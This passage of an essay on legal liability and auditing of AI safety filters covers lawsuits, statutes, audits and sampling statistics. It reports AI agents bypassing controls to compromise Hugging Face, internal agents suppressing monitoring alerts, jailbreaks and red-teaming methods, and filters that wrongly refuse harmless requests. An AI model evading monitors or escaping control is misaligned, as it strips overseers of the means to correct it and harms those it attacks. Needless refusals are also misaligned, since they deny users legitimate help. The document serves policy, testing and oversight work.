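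Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, but has not accepted that this was unlawful.

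Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning interference with a right the public shares. He wants court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation.

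OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the merits by early December.

Other states rely mainly on deception claims. Florida sued in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, and they cite guardrails that are easy to get around. A state suing for deception has to prove that the company described the filter misleadingly, not that the filter fell short of reasonable care. An honest statement that a filter will sometimes fail gives the company some protection against a deception claim but none against a negligence claim.

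### Filters for song lyrics

Two copyright cases concern AI models that reproduce song lyrics. An upload filter might also protect lyrics, but in these cases the filter has to check text that a model writes.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers complained that Claude gave users their song lyrics. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement on this part of the dispute. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails have failed, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond. Anthropic did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement did not settle whether it could lawfully train on the lyrics.

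The agreement is a sensible standard of care for misses because it sets no error rate and treats each failure as a reason to investigate. But it is one-sided, like the copyright rules for platforms. A publisher can complain when Claude reproduces song lyrics, while a critic whose lawful quotation Claude refuses has no role in the procedure.

The Munich Regional Court took a much stricter view in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had used simple prompts to obtain the lyrics of nine well-known songs from ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for the output. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and run the model, and the prompts had little influence on the output. The judgment was open to appeal when announced.

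The court also held that the model itself contained unlawful copies, because it had memorised the lyrics. On this reasoning, a perfect output filter would stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics but would leave the copies inside the model. A week earlier, however, the English High Court had held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. Whether a good filter is a full defence to a copyright claim therefore depends on how a country's law treats what a model has memorised.

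### Duty when the victim is a stranger

Garcia and the Raines sued over the deaths of users. People attacked by a user have a harder case, because ordinarily nobody has a duty to control a stranger. OpenAI makes this argument against a claimant who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

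Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal lawsuit concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, the federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case ended.

The reasoning in *Garcia* could help strangers too. AI Laws explains that the Florida court asked whether the companies had created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and could control that risk. A developer that gives the public a model capable of helping with an attack arguably does both. American courts also accept that conduct can be negligent because it gives someone else a foreseeable opportunity to do wrong. For example, a man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground cannot avoid liability just because a child pulled the trigger.

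A California appeals court recently refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The ruling suggests that foreseeable harm alone won't always create a duty. It is weak evidence about physical attacks, though, because a school district that spends more on counselling is further from the harm than a person who is shot.

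A known threat to a named person is the easiest case. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and the judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge made no finding of negligence, and the order restricted only one person, whereas a stricter filter would have restricted every user.

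But a rule that protected only victims the developer could identify would make little sense for the gravest misuse, because nobody can name in advance the people an engineered pathogen would kill. Under such a rule, a developer would owe a duty to a stalked woman it could identify, but not to the residents of a city attacked with a pathogen.

A developer will also find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, since it built the filter to prevent that misuse. The particular jailbreak may have been new, but courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not every detail of how it came about.

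### The T.J. Hooper and industry custom

Once there is a duty, the claimant has to show a breach by naming a precaution the developer should have taken. The developer may answer that its competitors didn't take that precaution either. The classic case on that argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which involved tugboats without working radios.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs on the same route had heard the weather service's radio warnings and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand noted that radio receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and found the two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working receivers.

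People often cite the case for the rule that custom is no defence. Hand's finding was narrower. He saw no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't. His broader remark, that courts must finally decide what care requires even if everyone neglects a precaution, went further than the case required, but American courts have followed it.

AI filters are now in much the same position as those radios. Anthropic has published designs for classifiers and says its latest one adds about 1% to computing costs. A developer that offers a model able to help with weapons, and relies on trained refusal alone, would struggle to defend itself by saying that its competitors do the same. It would do better with defences that don't rest on industry custom, such as that the method was too new when the harm occurred or would not work with its model.

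The comparison with radios leaves out the harm from blocking legitimate requests, which falls mainly on users. If a court counted only the developer's computing costs, nearly every filter would look as cheap as a radio.

### Causation when the user breaks the safeguard

Even if the filter was poor, the claimant has to show that a better one would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, adding an input classifier to trained refusal cut the success rate of replayed attack prompts from 14% to 2%, so the classifier stopped about 86% of the prompts that had beaten trained refusal. If a criminal sent one such prompt to a product without a classifier, the claimant could use that figure as a rough estimate of the chance that a classifier would have stopped him.

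Suppose, however, that the attacker would have kept trying new prompts. If each had an independent one-in-seven chance of beating the classifier, the classifier would have had a 54% chance of stopping four in a row, but only a 46% chance of stopping five. The claimant would win if the attacker would have given up after four attempts and lose if he would have made a fifth. Determined attackers make causation hardest to prove, although they are often the most dangerous. In such cases, the claimant would do better to argue that the developer should have monitored the account and closed it.

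The developer's other argument, that the user's deliberate crime was the real cause, is weak when the precaution was meant to prevent that crime. A filter is meant partly to resist people who try to get around it, so a developer whose filter is defective can't put all the blame on the user, just as a locksmith who installs a broken lock can't put it all on the burglar.

Blaming the user is a stronger defense when the user is also the person who was hurt. Courts in most American states reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and OpenAI's argument that Raine bypassed its safeguards may be relevant to that share. But Raine was 16, and in negligence cases courts usually judge a minor against other minors of the same age and experience. The terms of service may count for little if teenagers predictably ignore them and the company knows it.

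A stranger whom the user attacks did not bypass the filter, so a court cannot reduce her damages on that ground. She may still recover less than her full loss from the developer. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and grief. If a jury awarded $10 million for these and put 90% of the fault on the attacker, the developer would owe $1 million. The attacker would owe the other $9 million, but would probably be in prison and unable to pay.

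### Using a company's own records against it

The strongest evidence in these cases often comes from the defendant. The Raines compare successive versions of OpenAI's published guidelines. Bonta cites two recent OpenAI reports, one of which disclosed that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. The publishers suing Anthropic argued that its guardrails showed it knew users were asking for lyrics, and in October 2025 the judge let their claim about users' infringement proceed. Since *Cox*, a company is no longer liable for its customers' infringement just because it knew about it, so the publishers' argument is probably much weaker now.

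Such evidence can make careful developers look worse than careless ones. Suppose one developer tests its filter, finds ten weaknesses and repairs nine before somebody exploits the tenth. A second developer never tests its filter and leaves all ten in place. Only the first has a memo describing the exploited weakness, and it must hand that memo over. A lawyer who thought only about the next trial might therefore advise a client not to test its filter.

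American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the defendant improved its product after the injury. The parental controls OpenAI introduced after the Raines sued are therefore poor evidence of negligence. In California, however, the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, and it doesn't exclude tests a company ran before the injury.

Refusing to test is a bad strategy if courts ask what the developer should have known. Secrecy also has risks, as Bonta's comparison of 80 incidents with 27 illustrates. A company that publishes no guidelines usually still has to produce its internal ones once a lawsuit reaches the disclosure of evidence, so publication mostly helps claimants write a convincing complaint earlier.

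Developers could still be discouraged from testing, particularly for weaknesses they can't fix quickly. A court can limit this risk by considering what the developer did after finding a weakness. A memo that records the weakness, a temporary restriction and a repair date is evidence of care, but if the developer then does nothing for six months, the memo becomes evidence of a lack of care.

### Filters as defective products

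A claimant can challenge the developer's conduct in negligence or the product itself in product liability. For product liability, American law first requires that the software count as a product. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as one only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the California cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

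AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from claims over content supplied by others. The law fits a social network better than a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which composes its own answers. Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* that OpenAI has nevertheless raised it in its defense against the Raines' lawsuit.

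Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, if a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The National Law Review article points out that AI may not fit this analysis, because no particular line of code produces a given answer. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on how little developers understand about why a model produces particular words.

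This difficulty is much smaller for filters than for the models behind them. An expert can run the logged conversation through a second classifier or a lower threshold and see whether the alternative would have caught it. The expert can then test the same alternative on a large sample of harmless conversations and count how many it wrongly blocks. Without that second test, a claimant can always win by proposing a stricter filter, since one that blocks everything would have prevented every injury.

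The Raines can propose OpenAI's earlier rule of refusing to discuss self-harm as an alternative design. OpenAI's past use of the rule helps show that it was feasible, but doesn't show that it was safer overall, because the rule also turned away people whom a conversation might have helped.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker is liable, even if not at fault, when a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include how children predictably behave. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a model that a developer substantially modifies after that date may fall under the new rules.

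Several provisions would help someone injured after a filter fails. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, so if an attacker jailbreaks a defective filter, the developer can't deduct the attacker's share from the victim's compensation.

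The claimant must still show that the filter was defective, and one miss doesn't prove that, because nobody is entitled to expect a filter that no attacker can beat. Unless national law excludes the defence, a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence might cover a newly invented jailbreak, but not one that was already public. A developer can separately argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but this fails if the defect results from a missing safety update that was within the developer's control. The distinction in European law is therefore much the same as in negligence, even though the liability is called strict.

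The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which leaves a gap similar to Judge Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the older directive that bad advice in a health column did not make a newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Developers will probably argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is also information, and claimants will reply that they are suing over the safeguard that should have stopped it.

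A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Negligence claims over filters therefore depend on each member state's own law.

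### Claims by people who were wrongly blocked

These theories offer little help to a biology teacher whose harmless question a filter refused. She has suffered no injury that negligence law would compensate. The new Product Liability Directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, property damage and data loss, but not a disrupted lesson.

A contract claim is more promising if the user pays for the service. Suppose she pays $20 a month and the filter wrongly refuses 5% of her requests. If each request is worth the same, she loses about $1 a month. A million subscribers like her would lose $12 million a year, enough for a lawyer to consider a class action, but many American consumer contracts forbid class actions. Terms of service also usually let the company refuse requests, so she might have to show that it advertised the model as suitable for biology without mentioning the filter.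 European consumer law protects her somewhat better, since a paying customer can demand a lower price for a digital service that doesn't do what the contract promised.

In the United States, a user whom a filter wrongly refuses can't rely on the constitutional right to free speech, because it restricts the government and not private developers. A discrimination claim is possible if the filter refuses people because of their religion or race, or refuses harmless questions about one group far more often than about others. To prove it, the user would need the filter's error rates for each group, which usually only the developer has.

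Wrongly blocking a request can also cause physical harm. A patient might ask whether two medicines are dangerous together, get no answer and take both. She would have an injury, but the developer would argue that it had merely failed to help a stranger and that she could have asked a pharmacist. Her claim would be stronger if the developer had marketed the model for medical questions and she had reasonably relied on it. A security researcher whose work a filter delays has even less chance of winning a claim, because the people harmed are those whom criminals later attack through the unrepaired flaw. Those victims will probably never learn that a filter was involved.

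## What AI laws and audits now require of filters

Legislators have begun to set duties in advance for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The five laws that bear most directly on filters require effort or disclosure. None requires a specific result, such as a filter that stops every request for help with a weapon, and none sets an acceptable rate of misses or wrong blocks. Only the British law does much for people whom a filter blocks by mistake.

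| Law | What the company owes | What a wrongly blocked user gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Effort: assess and reduce systemic risks | Nothing specific |
| UK Online Safety Act | Effort: proportionate systems against illegal content | A complaint procedure and some regard for free expression |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure: publish a safety framework and follow it | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, much as in California | Nothing |
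| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Nothing |

### Duties of effort in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires their developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", to attack their own models in tests, and to report serious incidents. A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself put a developer in breach of the Act, but never testing the model against jailbreaks would.

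The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives more detail, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. In its safety chapter, they commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as filtering inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. Each developer decides how robust is sufficient by defining levels of risk, choosing in advance which it will accept, and adding a safety margin in case its measurements are wrong.

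That margin protects against misses, but the chapter has no matching margin against wrong blocks. A developer that blocks almost all biology queries, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, can therefore show compliance more easily than one that lets most of them through.

The Code's copyright chapter deals with models that reproduce protected works, such as the song lyrics in the GEMA case. Developers promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing outputs. The wording resembles the best-efforts duty in the Copyright Directive, but the Code leaves out the directive's ban on blocking lawful uses. It gives copyright owners a contact point for complaints but doesn't provide one for a critic whose lawful quotation the model refuses.

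Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take "proportionate" measures against illegal content. It comes closest to treating the removal of legal content as an error alongside the failure to catch illegal content. Platforms must have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression and must let people complain when their content is removed as illegal. Before recommending an automated detection tool in its codes, the regulator, Ofcom, must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the tool is.

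Ofcom's code on illegal content recommends that certain services compare uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images. The service should set the software to strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall", and have people check a suitable share of the matches. Ofcom gives no figures for the balance or the share. The phrase works fairly well for matching known images, where good software can score high on both measures, but it is much harder to apply to a classifier that looks for one dangerous request in 100,000. The threshold in the earlier example may have been right, even though 95% recall and 0.9% precision do not look balanced.

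The British Act is also poorly suited to chatbots. The version Parliament passed in 2023 covered services where people share content or search, so much of what a chatbot writes privately for one user fell outside it.

### Duties of disclosure in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to CalMatters, it requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the developer must follow it.

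California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own standard and then holds the developer to it. A developer that promises to test its filter against new jailbreaks every week but does so every month breaks the law, while one that promises a yearly test and carries it out complies, although its filter is probably worse. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Publishing the promises partly offsets that incentive, because customers, journalists and competitors can see how modest they are. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law protects whistleblowers, so an engineer who knows that a filter is weaker than the developer claims in its framework can report it more safely.

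The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contain something like a standard of care. They state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is the language of negligence, but findings only explain why a legislature acted. They impose no duty, so the state could not fine anyone for falling short of them, though a claimant in a negligence case could cite them as evidence of what California expects from a prudent developer.

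New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court or regulator would have had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing amendments that dropped this rule and brought the text close to California's. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar, apart from the audits in Illinois.

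All three also cover only the gravest harms. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions assistance with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine would fall far below that threshold, as would Grok's images of undressed women.

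Victims also cannot sue under these statutes. Wilson Sonsini reports that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, while California has no express bar but lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties. In Illinois the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The state's audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. These fines will matter less to such a company than bad publicity or a negligence suit that cites the violation.

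Congress may replace or add to these rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, describes three federal proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a regulator would have to decide, among other things, how good the model's filters must be. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, including rules on audits, in place of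 its own.

### What auditors found under the Digital Services Act

Europe already has some experience with compulsory audits. Under the Digital Services Act, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including handling complaints, publishing transparency reports and reducing systemic risks.

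For systemic risks, the Act requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with particular consideration for free expression and other rights. Those terms are hard to apply to a filter without examples. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, has published two annual surveys of what platforms do about such risks. In the second, the Board still declines to call any measure a good practice and warns companies not to read the survey as guidance on compliance.

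The Commission's rules for these audits require "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. It is more demanding than "limited assurance", under which an auditor reports only that nothing wrong came to light. An auditor can reach reasonable assurance by testing controls or by substantive testing. Testing controls means checking that the platform has a procedure, such as a monthly review of its classifier, and that staff follow it. Substantive testing means checking a sample of the platform's decisions. A filter can pass a test of controls and still make many mistakes if staff follow a poor procedure.

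KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second-year audits of 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, although auditors reached a negative conclusion on only 6% of the individual obligations, down from 11% the year before. One failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 80 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would pass them all less than 1% of the time. The overall opinion therefore does very little to distinguish careful platforms from careless ones.

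Auditors also differed in how they handled ongoing Commission investigations, which covered many points at X, Facebook and Instagram. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion without a negative finding on any obligation, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Many reports didn't consistently explain how the auditor had tested each obligation, so readers often can't tell whether the auditor examined actual decisions.

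Auditors noticed that some transparency reports lacked the required accuracy indicators for automated tools, and KPMG lists this among the comments attached to positive opinions. A platform could therefore pass while omitting the figure that comes closest to measuring how well its filter works. Later audits may be stricter now that platforms use the Commission's common template, but without a set method for measuring accuracy, auditors may still have no way to judge the figures platforms report.

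Something similar happened with the duty to apply restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule against careless wrong blocks. Every platform met it, but the auditors relied mostly on controls they had examined for other duties, so the result is weak evidence that platforms rarely remove lawful posts. Auditors were harsher about delays and paperwork, because deadlines are much easier to audit than judgments. Negative conclusions on the duty to inform users promptly of the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24%.

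### Auditing a promise in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's framework rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework duty for large developers also begins in 2028, a year after the duties on state disclosure and whistleblowers.

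Cooley (2026) regards Illinois's audit requirement as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. This is an improvement on California and New York, which, as Akerman points out, have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer keeps its promises. But the Illinois auditor checks the developer against the developer's own text. A company that promises 500 hours of expert attacks on each new filter and manages 450 would fail its audit, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and spends 20 hours on it would pass.

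Akerman compares the law to federal securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Investors can compare two companies' profits because accounting rules define profit, but no rule yet defines a miss rate or a wrong-block rate for an AI filter. The figures in two frameworks may therefore not be comparable, even if both companies report honestly.

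The law does put auditors in a stronger position than a private agreement would. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also review their frameworks every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But a developer can change a filter's threshold without changing its framework. In the earlier example, tightening the filter would block about 400,000 more harmless requests a day, and the developer might not have to revise its published framework.

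### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile agreed to give outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, desks, equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. That comparison is generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal powers of a government bank examiner.

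OpenAI followed in November with four organizations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, larger project that also had limits.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
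|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools like those of internal risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on models that are only in internal use |

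METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. Disclosing the redactions is much better than hiding them, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

The arrangement did not stop METR from disagreeing in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A disagreement like this can help a regulator because it shows exactly where the company's judgment needs checking.

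Evaluators' conversations with staff are the most contested point at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that no evaluator could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

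A bigger limitation for filters is what the assessments cover. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the first ones cover models during training and internal use. They examine, for example, whether a model would covertly work against its developers and whether monitoring would catch it. Nobody in the program is assigned to count the legitimate users, such as biology teachers, whom a filter turns away. Anthropic comes closer to assessing filters, since *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, the group that found a weak layer in OpenAI's biological safeguards, among the company's evaluators.

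Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI safety. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Her argument is about loss of control, and it is much weaker for filters, because a virologist can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen, and anyone can count refusals.

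### Measuring wrong blocks

An audit of a filter could begin with a random sample of real traffic. The model described earlier receives 100 million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, so a random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about 100 wrong blocks. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the count would fall between about 80 and 120, and the auditor could therefore put the rate between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. A sample of 1,000 requests would be nearly worthless, because more than a third of such samples would contain no wrong blocks.

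The auditor needs to read only the hundred or so requests that the filter blocked, which takes an afternoon. The auditor can treat the rest as harmless, because harmful requests are so rare that the sample of 100,000 contains about one. Reading the whole sample at two minutes per request would take more than 3,300 hours.

A complete log of blocks improves the estimate further. The log for that model would contain about 101,000 blocks a day. If the auditor reads a random 1,000 of them, about 990 will be harmless requests, and the margin of error on that share is less than one percentage point. Multiplying the share by the total number of blocks gives the number of wrong blocks that day to within about 1%, apart from cases on which competent reviewers disagree. This is precise enough to detect a 10% rise in wrong blocks from one month to the next.

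The overall rate would still not show how often the filter wrongly refuses the worst-affected users. In the earlier example of a filter that refuses 5% of biology requests, a sample of 100,000 requests contains about 1,000 on biology, which is enough to estimate the rate at between 3.7% and 6.3%. But if only one request in 10,000 concerns virology, the same sample contains about ten virology requests, far too few to estimate their refusal rate. The auditor would have to draw extra requests from the fields where mistakes are likely, and could add harmless questions written by specialists.

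The auditor also needs a definition of a block. Some filters, such as Fable 5's, divert requests to a weaker model. If the audit counted only outright refusals, these filters would appear to block almost nothing wrongly, so it should count diversions separately.

### Measuring misses

A random sample of traffic is hopeless for finding misses, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The auditor has to send requests already known to be harmful. Suppose she draws 3,000 at random from a large collection and the filter stops every one. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

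(1 − p)^3,000

If a filter's miss rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 trials is about 5%. At any higher rate, at least one miss would appear more than 95% of the time, so a tester who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, which is about 1% for 300 trials and about 0.01% for 30,000.

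The shortcut works only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests are really 30 ideas, each in 100 different wordings, and a filter that recognizes one wording of an idea recognizes them all. The auditor then effectively has only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to almost 10%. Test sets that a computer expanded from a short list of examples are especially likely to have this problem. Auditors should therefore report how many separate kinds of attack they tried as well as how many prompts.

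Even a perfectly drawn sample is weak evidence of how well a filter will work against people who adapt to it. If a filter misses 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

In expert red-teaming, specialists can change their attacks as they learn, which addresses this directly. If the auditor states the budget, including the experts' hours, skills and tools, the same shortcut gives a rough bound. If experts find nothing in 3,000 hours, we can be fairly confident that similar experts would find a hole less than once per 1,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the exercise costs $300,000, or 0.06% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will audit.

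This bound assumes that an attacker is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in the last, which is false when attackers learn as they go. In Anthropic's public challenge, every complete success came after the fifth day, so a red team that stopped then would have missed them all. Auditors can reduce the problem by giving experts a head start, such as a description of the filter or a version with one layer turned off, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

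They should also agree on methods. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Unless audits use the same set of harmful tasks and the same budget, a developer whose auditor worked for 50 hours could report fewer failures than one whose auditor worked for 3,000.

### Change logs and repairs

Developers can change a filter at any time, so an audit in March may describe a filter that is no longer in use by June. A change log solves much of this problem. Each entry would record the date of the change, the reason for it, the categories and thresholds affected, and the results of the same tests before and after. An entry for Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 could have given an auditor the miss rates missing from the announcement.

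A log would also show short failures, like the bug that briefly caused Meta to wrongly remove more content, and how long it took someone to notice them.

For known holes in a filter, the most useful figure is the time from the first credible report to a working repair. Suppose a developer learned of 20 jailbreaks in a year, fixed 19 in one day each and left one open for 60 days. The median repair time is one day, but that single jailbreak accounts for 60 of the combined 79 days that the holes were open. An audit should report the slowest repairs along with the median.

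The auditor has to test the repair too. A developer in a hurry may block only the exact wording in the report, so that the same method still works when reworded. Sending 20 new variations a week later would reveal this with little effort. She can also submit a new jailbreak through the ordinary reporting channel and track what happens and how long it takes.

### Privacy, independence and secret tests

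People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an audit sample would contain some of those conversations. Reading only blocked requests reduces the intrusion, from 100,000 conversations to about 100 in the example above. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, see the text without names or account details, and take away only the counts. Some details would still identify people, and mentioning a rare disease and a small town may be enough. Users should therefore at least know that an auditor might read what they write.

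The auditor has to draw the sample herself. If the developer picks the 1,000 blocks, it can leave out the embarrassing ones, and careful reading won't correct that. It would be enough for the developer to finalize the log before the auditor chooses entries using random numbers.

Under the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor also may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten consecutive years. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

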